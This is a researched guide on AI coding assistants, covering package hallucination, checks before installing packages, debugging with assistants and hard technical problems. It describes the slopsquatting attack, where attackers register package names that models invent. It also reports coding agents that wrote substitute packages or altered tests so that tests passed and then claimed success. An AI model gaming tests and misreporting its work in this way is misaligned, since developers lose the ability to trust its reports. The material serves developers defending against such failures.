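Developers install packages from a registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the names of any packages it recommends that don't exist, and publish harmful code under one of those names. A developer who later installs that package because an assistant recommended it gets the attacker's code, which may run during installation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

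The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly, and they often do. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and reran each ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Different models also invent the same names. Churilov found 104 that all five models in his test produced, though outsiders can't register some of them, such as four in a section of npm that one organization controls.

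There is less evidence of harm. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months, but some probably came from automated systems that copy or scan the registry.

Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models produced them. Other people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The list of 104 names had been online by accident for most of that time, and those names were registered no more often than the rest, although the test could have detected only a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. A developer is therefore unlikely to install malware this way on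 any given day, but a single installation can expose passwords and source code.

### How often models invent packages

The baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript with 16 models, the newest from early 2024. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task would need. They looked up every name in a list of the registry's packages.

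The commercial models, all versions of GPT, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%.

Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, checks the names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. For DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, 4.8% of mentions were invented, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared among these five. All five invented packages more often in Python (about 4–6% of mentions) than in JavaScript (about 2–3%).

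GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. An assistant can therefore look safer on the per-answer measure by returning usable code less often.

None of the five models could search the web or query a registry. The two Claude models ran without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal setting, and Gemini and DeepSeek used their defaults. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for models released since then.

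The rate also depends on what researchers count as an invented package. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6–6.1% of mentions. These fell by about a fifth in version 4, mostly because Churilov stopped counting correct import lines as invented when the module name differs from the package name, as with `import cv2` for the package `opencv-python`. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate of 24.7% for eight models. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised it to 32.3%.

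The same problem affects the figures for Rust, whose packages are called crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22% of crate references from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, were invented. Nearly half of these were incorrect references to parts of Rust's standard library, which give an attacker little to exploit. Five of the ten most common "inventions" are probably errors in how the study extracted names. `thashset` and `trefcell`, for instance, look like the standard types `HashSet` and `RefCell` with a stray "t" from a tab character. Rust downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file lists it, so an invented name that appears only in the code installs nothing.

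### From benchmark rates to daily work

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an invented package in 2.75% of its answers. If a developer asks for 20 pieces of code and each has that chance independently, the chance of at least one invented package is

1 − 0.9725^20 ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. With Sonnet's rate for Python answers (5.1%) it is 65%, and with its rate for JavaScript answers (0.6%) it is 11%.

These figures are not predictions for a real working day. Twenty questions about one project tend to involve the same few packages, so the mistakes cluster, and the chance of seeing at least one is lower than the formula gives. Half of the benchmark prompts also come from package descriptions and practically ask for a specialized package. On those prompts, the five models invented about 5% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 2–3% on the Stack Overflow questions. Developers extending an existing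 project mostly use packages they have already installed. However, the prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which could make the measured rates too low.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how often assistants invent packages in real use. It examined ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5. Of the 1,984 different Python modules that ChatGPT used, 285 (14.4%) did not exist, and neither did 21 of 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%). But these percentages count each name once, however often it appeared. No name that appeared in hundreds of snippets was invented, and 210 of the 285 invented Python names appeared only once, so invented names must make up a much smaller share of all mentions.

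Khanmohammadi and colleagues also gave some of the same prompts to five newer open models and concluded that newer models hallucinate less. Their numbers only partly support this. The share of invented names was slightly lower for Python (47 of 403, or 11.7%) but higher for JavaScript (21 of 325, or 6.5%).

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, looking up packages before answering cut the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. But when Zheng and colleagues gave three open models the five most relevant Rust crates for each task, the rate fell by only one or two points for two models and rose slightly for the third.

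Coding agents can discover that a package is missing when the installation fails, but they don't always report it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package the agents had no credentials to download. They could make the tests pass only by writing a substitute or changing the tests, and one agent, SetupX, has reported success after using a substitute. When an agent says a project is installed and its tests pass, it is worth checking whether the agent created any files named after a missing package.

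### When the request names something that doesn't exist

Sometimes the developer, rather than the model, supplies the invented name, perhaps from an old ticket, a colleague's memory or another chat. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls the result induced hallucination, and calls it natural hallucination when the model invents the name itself.

Dasu and colleagues tested this with the 270 impossible requests described earlier and 91 similar ones that had a solution. Of the 17 models' answers to the impossible requests, 54% were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest handled the request sensibly without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The refusals did not come from general caution, since only one of the models' 1,547 answers to the solvable requests was a wrong refusal.

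The models caught misspelled package names more often than made-up ones. When a request misspelled a real package, they caught the mistake 86% of the time. When it named a correctly spelled but nonexistent npm package, they went along with it 94% of the time. They did so 87% of the time for Rust crates, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java libraries.

The models also often added convincing details. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models, but when asked how to use a nonexistent npm package for cleaning HTML, it attributed the package to Microsoft and described its options.

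DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested in both studies, went along with every nonexistent npm package and Rust crate that Dasu and colleagues named. In Churilov's test, only 2.9% of the JavaScript packages it mentioned were invented. The 94% is not the rate at which models invent npm packages on their own.

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms than at recognizing nonexistent packages:

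| Model size (parameters) | Hallucinated on theoretical impossibilities | Hallucinated on plausible nonexistent packages and features | Of these, npm packages and Rust crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The likely reason is the training text. Many textbooks explain that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, and a model that has learned this can apply it to a new request. But no text lists the package names that nobody has registered, and an unfamiliar name could belong to a package released after training. A misspelling is easier to catch because it closely resembles a name the model has seen thousands of times.

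MiniMax-M3 was the exception among the large models, with a rate of 50% on npm packages and Rust crates. It also reasoned at great length, and on 28 of 361 prompts it reached its output limit before answering. All 17 models were open-weight, so leading commercial models may do better. Most of the hallucinations came without a caveat.

The safer way to ask is to describe the need and leave the name out:

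> Is there a maintained npm package that removes unsafe tags from user-supplied HTML? Link to its npm page and its documentation.

A developer who already has a package's name can check whether the package exists by searching the registry, which takes a few seconds and is more reliable than asking an assistant that can't search.

### Old versions of real packages

Current agents may be more likely to choose an old version of a real package than to invent a package. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks that named no packages, running each task three times. When the agent used the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 requested an outdated version in 29% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The study doesn't give a rate for invented names.

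The average combines very different results. Neither agent requested an outdated version of the expected package from PyPI or npm, where they mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release. Both agents requested an outdated version every time for GitHub Actions, which automates tasks such as running tests on GitHub. It has no install command, so the agents typed version numbers from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1.

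Models can also mistake a real version for an invented one. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks outdated versions and gives the agent the version to use instead. In one run, DeepSeek rejected the correction on the grounds that "v7 doesn't exist" and treated the message as possibly planted to manipulate it.

A developer can avoid most of this by running a command such as `npm install react` or `uv add numpy` without a version number, and by looking up the current release where no such command exists. The latest version isn't always the right one, though. Both agents sometimes deliberately chose an older release because newer ones would not work with the machine's version of the programming language.

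### What to check before installing a package

Installing a package can run its code, so the first four checks come before installation.

1. **Registry page.** Search for the exact name on PyPI or npm. If there is no page, the package is not publicly available there, and a different spelling from the assistant needs the same check. Don't guess the package name from an import line.
2. **Age and owner.** See when the first version came out, who publishes the package and whether the page links to its source code. *Importing Phantoms* counts a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned about it. This doesn't apply to an assistant that found the package by searching.
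3. **Documentation.** Find the project's own website or code repository and compare its install command with the assistant's. Then look up each unfamiliar function and parameter in the documentation for the version you will install.
4. **Lock file.** This file records the exact version of every package in a project, including packages that other packages need. If the name is already there, the project already uses it. If it is new, `npm install --package-lock-only` updates the file without installing anything, so you can see what else the package would bring in. Saving the file with the code gives colleagues the same versions.
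5. **Type checker.** After installation, run a type checker on the new code before running the code itself.

Checking a package's age and owner matters because a registry page proves only that somebody has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a detector on code from two open Llama models. The detector flagged a package name as hallucinated 179 times, counting repeats, and in half of those cases the name existed on PyPI.

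A flagged name isn't necessarily a trap. The detector flagged `skimage`, which is the correct import name for the package `scikit-image`. It relied mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the page linked to GitHub, and a simple rule using two features worked as well as the trained classifier. A person can check the maintainers and the link in a minute. But an attacker can link to somebody else's repository, so it is safer to start from the project's own documentation and follow its link to the registry.

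Teams that use agents can automate the registry check. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, but their tool blocked the change because the package was not in the registry. The tool would have allowed the latest version of a malicious package that was in the registry, so somebody still has to check who owns the package.

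### What a type checker can and can't find

Type checkers, such as Mypy and Pyright for Python, are static analysis tools that compare each call with the library's own definitions without running the code. One AI-written line, `CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')`, uses a real class from the machine-learning library scikit-learn but passes it a parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, that doesn't exist. A type checker can report this error if it can read the definition of `CountVectorizer`.

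The example comes from Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They tested static analysis on code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for three sets of Python problems. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the answers with library hallucinations, depending on the model and the problems. The researchers then read 200 such answers from each set and judged how many a static tool could ever catch:

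| Problem set | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX (short requests, 79 libraries) | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench (139 libraries) | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Many of the warnings were therefore about something else in the code. The study also defined library hallucinations broadly, counting any answer that crashed with one of four kinds of Python error. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, about a third of the sampled cases came from unclear requests or expected outputs. A type checker should do better on plainly invented names than these percentages suggest, but the study doesn't report a separate rate for them.

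Static analysis misses many errors that depend on the data. For example, `np.random.choice(a=[(3,3),(3,4)])` uses a real NumPy function and parameter, but it fails because `a` must be a one-dimensional list. A type checker misses this error because the library's type information doesn't include the number of dimensions. It also can't detect that a spreadsheet column mixes numbers and text. Running the code on a small sample of the real data will reveal both problems.

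Some hallucinations pass every automated check. Dasu and colleagues studied answers to requests for plausible but nonexistent packages and features. In 18% of the hallucinated answers, the code could run, and the false claim appeared only in a comment, a name or the explanation. Checking the registry page or running a type checker won't catch these errors, so the developer has to compare what the code does with what the answer says it does.

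A type checker can also flag a feature that used to exist. Older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib had a parameter called `use_line_collection`, which later versions removed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give it as an example of an imaginary feature. The documentation for the installed version shows what to use now, whereas an assistant working from memory may suggest another outdated call.

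Sending the warnings back to an assistant fixes crashes more often than wrong answers. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave Pyright's output to OpenAI's o3-mini for repair, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the correct result rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

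## Finding and fixing bugs with an assistant

Debugging begins with a failure, such as a crash or a wrong result, and ends when the developer has removed the fault in the code that caused it. An assistant can help at every step. The main danger is a wrong explanation of the bug, because a fix based on it can still make the failure go away.

### What an assistant can do at each step

In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed 12 professional developers working on 17 debugging tasks in their own projects. Seven worked with a researcher watching, and five were livestreaming. On average, reproducing the problem took 12% of the time, working out the cause took 57%, writing a fix took 13% and validating it took 18%. In nine of the 17 tasks, the developer tried a fix and then had to return to working out the cause. An assistant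 that only writes fixes faster therefore speeds up a small part of the work. The study left out livestreams in which AI-generated attempts dominated, so these shares describe people who did most of the debugging themselves.

An assistant can write a test from a bug report to reproduce the failure, but the test may not trigger the bug. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 the faulty functions and failing tests for 832 known Java bugs, and asked for additional tests. A useful test had to fail on the buggy program and pass once the developers' real fix was in place. Only 48% of GPT-5's tests did both, along with 35% of DeepSeek's and 31% of Claude's. In a sample of 185 bad tests, a quarter left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Any new test is worth running on the unfixed code first, to see whether it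 fails as the report describes.

The next step is to form an explanation of the bug. The developers in Li and Coblenz's study rarely stated a precise hypothesis. They followed vague suspicions and tried to learn just enough about the code to fix the bug. Assistants are useful for this quick learning. One developer, stuck on a syntax error after a long search through the documentation, asked Claude Sonnet about the data structure involved and then fixed the error. Another had an assistant explain what some text-formatting code did. That developer also asked for a fix, but the suggestions didn't work, so the developer wrote one by hand.

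To locate the cause, developers read the code, print values or pause the program in a debugger. If the program used to work, they can also use `git bisect`, which finds the change that broke it by repeatedly testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one. *Time Travel* (Wang and Hong, 2025) used a model to classify each version as good or bad from its code changes, for cases where no reliable test exists. OpenAI's o1-mini got every step right in 23 of 31 searches, and a DeepSeek model trained for the task did so in 25. But o1-mini failed all eight searches that involved error handling or launch safeguards. The models are old and the sample is small. If a script can detect the failure, it is a better way to check each version than a model.

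Assistants write fixes quickly once the cause of a bug is clear. Validating a fix means rerunning the case that failed and then trying other cases that the change might have broken. A coding agent can run these checks itself.

### Valid fixes and correct fixes

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes valid fixes from correct ones. A valid fix compiles and removes the observed failures, and a correct fix also removes the fault that caused them.

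For example, the following Python function should return the position of a value in a sorted list, or −1 if the value isn't there. It uses binary search, which looks at the middle item and then discards the half that can't contain the value:

```python
def find(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
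        if items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

A user reports that `find([10, 20, 30, 40], 40)` returns −1 instead of 3. An assistant might say that `hi` starts one position too low, so the search never reaches the last item, and suggest starting with `hi = len(items)`. This kind of mistake is common in binary searches, and the call does return 3 after the change. But searching the same list for 20, which used to work, now returns −1.

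The fault is in the loop condition. `while lo < hi` stops when one candidate is left, without looking at it. The correct fix is to leave `hi` alone and write `while lo <= hi`. Here is what each version returns for the list `[10, 20, 30, 40]`:

| Version | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 (not in the list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| `hi = len(items)` | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
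| `hi = len(items)` and `<=` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | crash |
| `<=` only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The third row shows what a developer might get by reporting the new failure and applying the assistant's next suggestion on top of the first. The search now finds every value in the list, but looking for 50 makes the program read a fifth item that doesn't exist.

For such a small function, a few lines can compare `find` with Python's built-in `index` on many inputs:

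```python
for n in range(9):
    items = [10 * i for i in range(n)]
    for target in range(-5, 10 * n + 5, 5):
        expected = items.index(target) if target in items else -1
        assert find(items, target) == expected
```

This test rejects the first three versions and accepts the last. Rerunning only the reported case would have accepted all but the original.

### How developers ask for help

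*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to assistants in the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. The messages came from 11,579 chats that the developers had saved in public projects. A language model sorted the messages by purpose, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

Developers reported a failure in 24.0% of the messages. They described the symptoms in 14.8% of all messages, pasted an error log in 8.8%, and said that an earlier fix hadn't worked in 3.8%. Some messages did more than one of these. Another 0.7% were bare commands such as "fix it". About a third of all messages were no longer than 50 characters.

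Developers rarely suggested what in the code might be causing the failure. They often wrote something like "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. Tang and colleagues see such messages as a low-effort first try, since the developer can add detail later if the assistant doesn't find the problem. In an editor, the assistant may be able to open the relevant files itself, so a short message doesn't always leave it without enough information.

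But the assistant can't tell from "still not working" whether the same error came back or a new one replaced it. In the binary-search example, that phrase would leave out the most useful clue, that 40 now works and 20 has stopped working.

In 968 longer chats that centred on debugging, failure reports also rose from 44% of messages near the start to 60% near the end. The chats don't show how many of these bugs the developers eventually fixed. Two-thirds of the projects had only one contributor, so company teams may work differently.

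### An experiment with nine bugs

Huang and colleagues, at the Constructor Institute in Switzerland, tested whether an assistant helps people find correct fixes. They recruited volunteers without mentioning AI and randomly assigned them to work with GPT-4o mini or without AI. Four people in the AI group didn't show up, which left 10 with AI and 15 without. Participants had up to two hours for nine buggy programs and couldn't use a search engine.

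The programs were in Eiffel, which lets programmers write each function's requirements into the code. A tool called AutoProof then tries to prove that the function meets those requirements for every permitted input. Passing this check is much stronger evidence of correctness than passing tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought of. The bugs included a calculator that added when it should have subtracted, a clock that accepted 24 as an hour, and a faulty binary search for the first occurrence of a value.

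The AI group's lowest, median and highest results were all below those of the group without AI. People without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks and on the second-hardest one, but nobody using it solved the hardest task, the binary search for the first occurrence.

Novices did clearly better with AI than without it, but among experienced programmers, those without AI did somewhat better. People who knew Eiffel well may have been an exception, perhaps because they could quickly tell good suggestions from bad ones. However, splitting 10 people by experience leaves only a handful in each group.

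Experienced programmers sent an average of 4.9 prompts each, and novices sent 25. People sent an average of 2.8 prompts for each task they solved and 3.6 for each one they didn't. Just under half of the prompts contained code, and 44% contained output from the compiler or AutoProof. Half of the AI group never pasted any of the assistant's code into their programs, and only one pasted fix made it into a final solution.

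Ten people are too few to measure the effect of AI on debugging, and the researchers deliberately left out detailed statistical analysis. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024 that had probably seen little Eiffel code in training, and it couldn't run AutoProof to check its suggestions. A current coding agent with access to the prover might do far better, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading assistants. The study's more lasting contribution comes from about 50 hours of screen recordings, which let the researchers watch people get stuck.

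### The hallucination loop

In several sessions, programmers fell into what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The assistant misidentifies the cause of the bug, the programmer tries its fix, AutoProof rejects the result, and the programmer tries to repair the fix or asks for another. Each suggestion looks reasonable, so the programmer keeps going without coming closer to the cause. This typically happened on the two hardest tasks, for which GPT-4o mini couldn't produce a correct fix.

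Some programmers made small changes to a rejected fix, hoping one would work. Others based their prompts on a wrong theory of their own, such as that the mistake was in the written requirements, and the assistant followed that theory.

A loop can continue even after the assistant has named the right fix. One person pasted the code for the hardest task, and the assistant listed several problems and possible fixes. One fix was correct, but others were irrelevant, and the assistant did not indicate which was most likely to work. The person tried them one by one and gave up before reaching the correct one.

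The most successful participants supplied the code or the tool's output, decided for themselves which suggestions made sense, and applied only those. They also added information to their prompts as they went.

### Clearer error messages

A larger and more recent trial, *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026), tested a narrower kind of help, AI-written error messages. It gave 103 people one short Python bug each and three attempts to fix it. Some saw Python's own error message, while others saw either a short AI-written hint about the repair or a longer AI-written explanation of the cause.

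People found the short hints clearer and less tiring to read than Python's messages. Sixty percent of participants fixed the bug with Python's message, compared with 71% with the short hint and 73% with the longer explanation. Neither these differences nor those in the time people took were statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, but the results suggest that how helpful people find a message is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

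The results also conflict with the Constructor Institute's finding about novices. Among the less skilled participants, 46% fixed the bug with Python's message, 54% with the short hint and 42% with the longer explanation. Among the more skilled, the figures were 68%, 82% and 90%. So any benefit seems to have gone mainly to the more skilled group. The groups were small in both studies, and it remains unclear who gains most.

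AI-written error messages may help most when the original message is misleading. For one bug, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Two of the six skilled participants who saw that message fixed the bug, compared with nine of the 11 who saw either AI version.

Although the trial is recent, its model is not. The messages came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

### How often models repair the wrong thing

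Cai and colleagues tested much stronger models on their 832 Java bugs, all from real projects. When the models saw only the faulty functions, their patches passed all of the developers' tests for 26% of bugs with GPT-5 and 21% with each of the other two. The models did better when they also saw the failing tests:

| What the model received and did | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
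| Faulty functions only | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| Also failing tests; wrote a patch, then more tests | 47% | 37% | 35% |
| Also failing tests; predicted which lines would run, then wrote a patch | 56% | 48% | 37% |

A failing test contains information that the function alone doesn't, including what the result should have been. The gap between the last two rows suggests that having the model trace the code before proposing a fix also helps, though Claude gained little from it.

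The researchers then compared 812 patches with the developers' own fixes and judged 72.7% of them faulty. Of the faulty patches, 45.9% changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug, even though the models had received only the functions that needed changing. Finding those functions is often a large part of fixing a bug. Another 18.5% changed relevant code but took the wrong approach. Cai and colleagues call all the faulty patches hallucinations, but most contained ordinary code errors, and only about 11% referred to something that doesn't exist.

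About 16% of the faulty patches passed every test. Judging from the published figures, roughly three in ten of the patches that passed were wrong. In one case, a charting library failed when it copied an empty series. The developers changed the copying code to duplicate the underlying data properly, while Claude only added a special case for empty series. Another bug required the same change in two places, and Claude made it in only one.

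These models had one attempt and couldn't run code or open other files. Agents that can do so perform much better. However, SWE-bench counts any patch that passes the tests as a success, so their scores may also include patches that don't correctly fix the bug.

### Recognizing a wrong explanation

An assistant usually explains a bug before or after fixing it, and the explanation can reveal a mistake that the tests miss. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, checked 1,756 explanations by hand and found that 69.3% were wrong. The rate was 57.1% for a repair agent running on GPT-4o, and 70.7% and 87.5% for two systems built on CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

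In one case, a function sometimes returned nothing because it didn't check whether a piece of text was missing. One system claimed that returning the text was the mistake. Its patch passed every available test, but a reader who knew what the function was supposed to do could have rejected the explanation. The reviewers took about three minutes to check each explanation with the bug report and the developers' fix in front of them, and it would presumably take longer without the fix.

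Asking the model again is not a reliable way to check its explanation. The researchers compared several new answers with the original and, separately, quoted the explanation back to the model and asked, "Is this statement not true?" They scored each method by averaging the share of wrong explanations it caught and the share of right ones it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. Both methods scored between 49% and 54% on all three systems.

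The researchers' own method, MetaReJ, checks whether the model contradicts itself. It makes ten altered copies of the program, five with the same bug and five that behave differently. The model explains how to repair each copy and then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original program. Only the explanations for the first five should apply. If more than half of the model's judgments are wrong, MetaReJ flags the original explanation.

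Across the three systems, 88–96% of the explanations it flagged were wrong, but it caught only 50–72% of the wrong ones. It caught half of the GPT-4o agent's wrong explanations and flagged 9% of the right ones. These rates imply that about 42% of the agent's unflagged explanations were also wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation, but a missing flag is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

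MetaReJ mostly failed when a model repeated the same mistake. For example, a function that generates random strings failed when given an empty set of characters. The model attributed the failure to an unrelated condition that compares two numbers with zero, and MetaReJ didn't catch the error. Because a model can be consistently wrong, developers need evidence from the program itself. Calling the function with an empty set and then with a non-empty one would have tested the model's explanation.

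### A procedure for debugging with an assistant

Start by reproducing the failure with the smallest input you can find, and save it as a test. Then give the assistant the evidence:

- the exact input or command, the expected result and the actual result
- the complete error message, including the list of function calls that led to it
- the function that fails, the code that calls it and any failing test
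- the versions of the language and libraries, and what changed since the program last worked

Engineers should remove passwords and personal data from logs before pasting them. If they have a theory about the cause, they should label it as a guess or leave it out of the first message, so that the assistant considers other possibilities.

Before asking for a fix, ask for rival explanations and a way to choose between them:

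> `find([10, 20, 30, 40], 40)` returns -1, but it should return 3. Searching for 20 or 30 works. The function is below. Trace this call line by line, but don't change the code yet. Then give me two or three possible causes and, for each one, a call whose result would distinguish it from the others.

The search range might leave out the last item, or the loop might stop before checking the last remaining candidate. If the first explanation were right, searching for 10 should work, but `find([10, 20, 30, 40], 10)` also returns −1. That rules out the first explanation and fits the second. Running this call would have saved the developer from making the fix that broke the search for 20.

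Developers should run the tests themselves, or have a coding agent run them and show the output. They should report what happened, including any result that contradicts the assistant's explanation. If none of the explanations fits the results, the next step is to gather more evidence, perhaps by printing `lo`, `hi` and `mid` on each pass through the loop.

When one explanation fits all the results, an engineer can ask for the smallest change that removes the cause, shown as a diff (a list of the lines added and removed). Huang and colleagues recommend asking for a diff, which is easier to review than a rewritten function. The engineer can then check each changed line against the explanation. A change the explanation doesn't account for is a warning sign, and so is a special case for the reported input.

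Developers should check a fix by rerunning the original failing case, then the project's existing tests, and then some inputs that nobody has reported. The most useful of these are often edge cases, such as an empty list, a single item, the first and last items, and a value that isn't there. If the assistant writes new tests, at least one should fail on the old code, and developers should be able to say why each expected result is right without relying on the assistant's explanation. In Cai and colleagues' study, some model-written tests passed on the model's own wrong patch and failed on the real fix.

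It makes sense to stop prompting the assistant when two fixes have failed and you have learned nothing new about the cause. The exact number is a matter of judgement, but in the Constructor Institute experiment people sent more prompts on the tasks they failed than on those they solved, so persistence alone is a poor strategy. It also makes sense to stop if the assistant returns to an idea you have already ruled out, or if each fix creates a new failure.

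A developer can start afresh by undoing all the failed changes and opening a new chat, so that the old explanation is no longer in the model's context. The new prompt should include the original evidence and test results but leave out the assistant's earlier reasoning. For example, it can include the test result "Searching for 10 also returns −1", but not "the search range is one item too short", which would lead the model back to the same mistake. If the new chat produces no testable explanation, the developer can step through the failing case in a debugger to the first unexpected value and ask about that line.

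## Taking a hard technical problem to an assistant

Some problems take a skilled engineer hours or days, even with good tests and access to all the code. Whether an assistant is worth trying on such a problem depends largely on how easily the engineer can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Three kinds of hard problem

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can take years of computing, but anyone who has the primes can confirm them with one multiplication. Similarly, a bug can be hard to fix, but a reliable failing test makes a proposed fix easy to check, provided the test is thorough enough to reject a fix that only hides the fault.

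Answers to other problems are hard to check. Suppose two programs take jobs from a shared queue, and about once in 1,000 jobs both process the same one. An assistant proposes a fix, and a run of 100 jobs shows no duplicates. This is weak evidence, because the unfixed code would pass the same test about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Reducing that chance to 5% would take a run of about 3,000 jobs. A fix for a failure in a live system can be even harder to check if the failure depended on traffic that nobody can replay.

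A problem can also be hard because nobody has settled the goal. "Make the checkout page less confusing" and "Should we split this program into separate services?" depend on priorities the team may not have agreed on. An assistant will usually produce a plausible answer anyway, but the team can't judge it until they decide what they want.

Assistants are best suited to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, because there a wrong answer costs little. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. Twenty attempts then have an 88% chance of including a right answer (1 − 0.9^20), and a perfect test will find it. With an imperfect test, some wrong answers get through. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* is the chance that a wrong answer passes the test, then

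share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.2, only 36% of the accepted answers are right. A model often repeats its mistakes, so the attempts aren't independent and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is usually below 88%.

### Three bugs in a signature algorithm

Cryptographic code is hard to debug but often easy to test. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* (2025), Filippo Valsorda described using Claude Code to debug his new implementation of ML-DSA, a method of signing data meant to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda, a professional maintainer of the Go programming language, had written the code in four days, and it rejected every valid signature.

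The prompt described this symptom and gave the test command and the folder containing the code. It also said that the signatures were right, because they matched published test values, but that one intermediate value differed between signing and verification. Claude Code, running Opus 4.1, found the fault as soon as it read the code. It then wrote a small test to confirm the explanation, changed the code and ran the existing tests, which passed.

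The fault involved the "high bits" of certain large numbers. A number's high bits are roughly the number of times a fixed constant goes into it, so if the constant were 1,000, the high bits of 7,342 would be 7. Valsorda had written a function that took the high bits of numbers and encoded them, and he used it for both signing and verification. But in verification the numbers were already high bits, so the function took the high bits a second time, in effect turning the 7 into 0.

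Valsorda then went back to an older version of the code, which had two bugs that Valsorda had already fixed by hand, and gave Claude Code each one in a fresh session:

| Symptom | Fault | Valsorda's search | Claude Code's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification rejected every signature | The code took the high bits twice | Gave up for the day after half an hour | A few minutes |
| Signing never finished | Two constants had the wrong values | An hour or two | Less time than Valsorda |
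| Signatures didn't match the test values | A value was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes | Easier than the constants | Longer than for the constants, with some wrong turns |

Claude Code found all three bugs, but it needed supervision. It stopped after correcting the constants, although the tests were still failing. Valsorda called its first fix mediocre and replaced it with a cleaner one, and its last fix was incomplete. He didn't mind, because an engineer who only wants to know where a bug is can confirm the location and write the fix without trusting the assistant's code.

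How hard a bug was for a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for the model. Valsorda found the third bug easier than the second, but Claude Code had more trouble with it. Valsorda had expected the first attempt to fail, and admitted to still lacking "a good intuition for when to invoke AI tools".

### The origin of the NIST seeds

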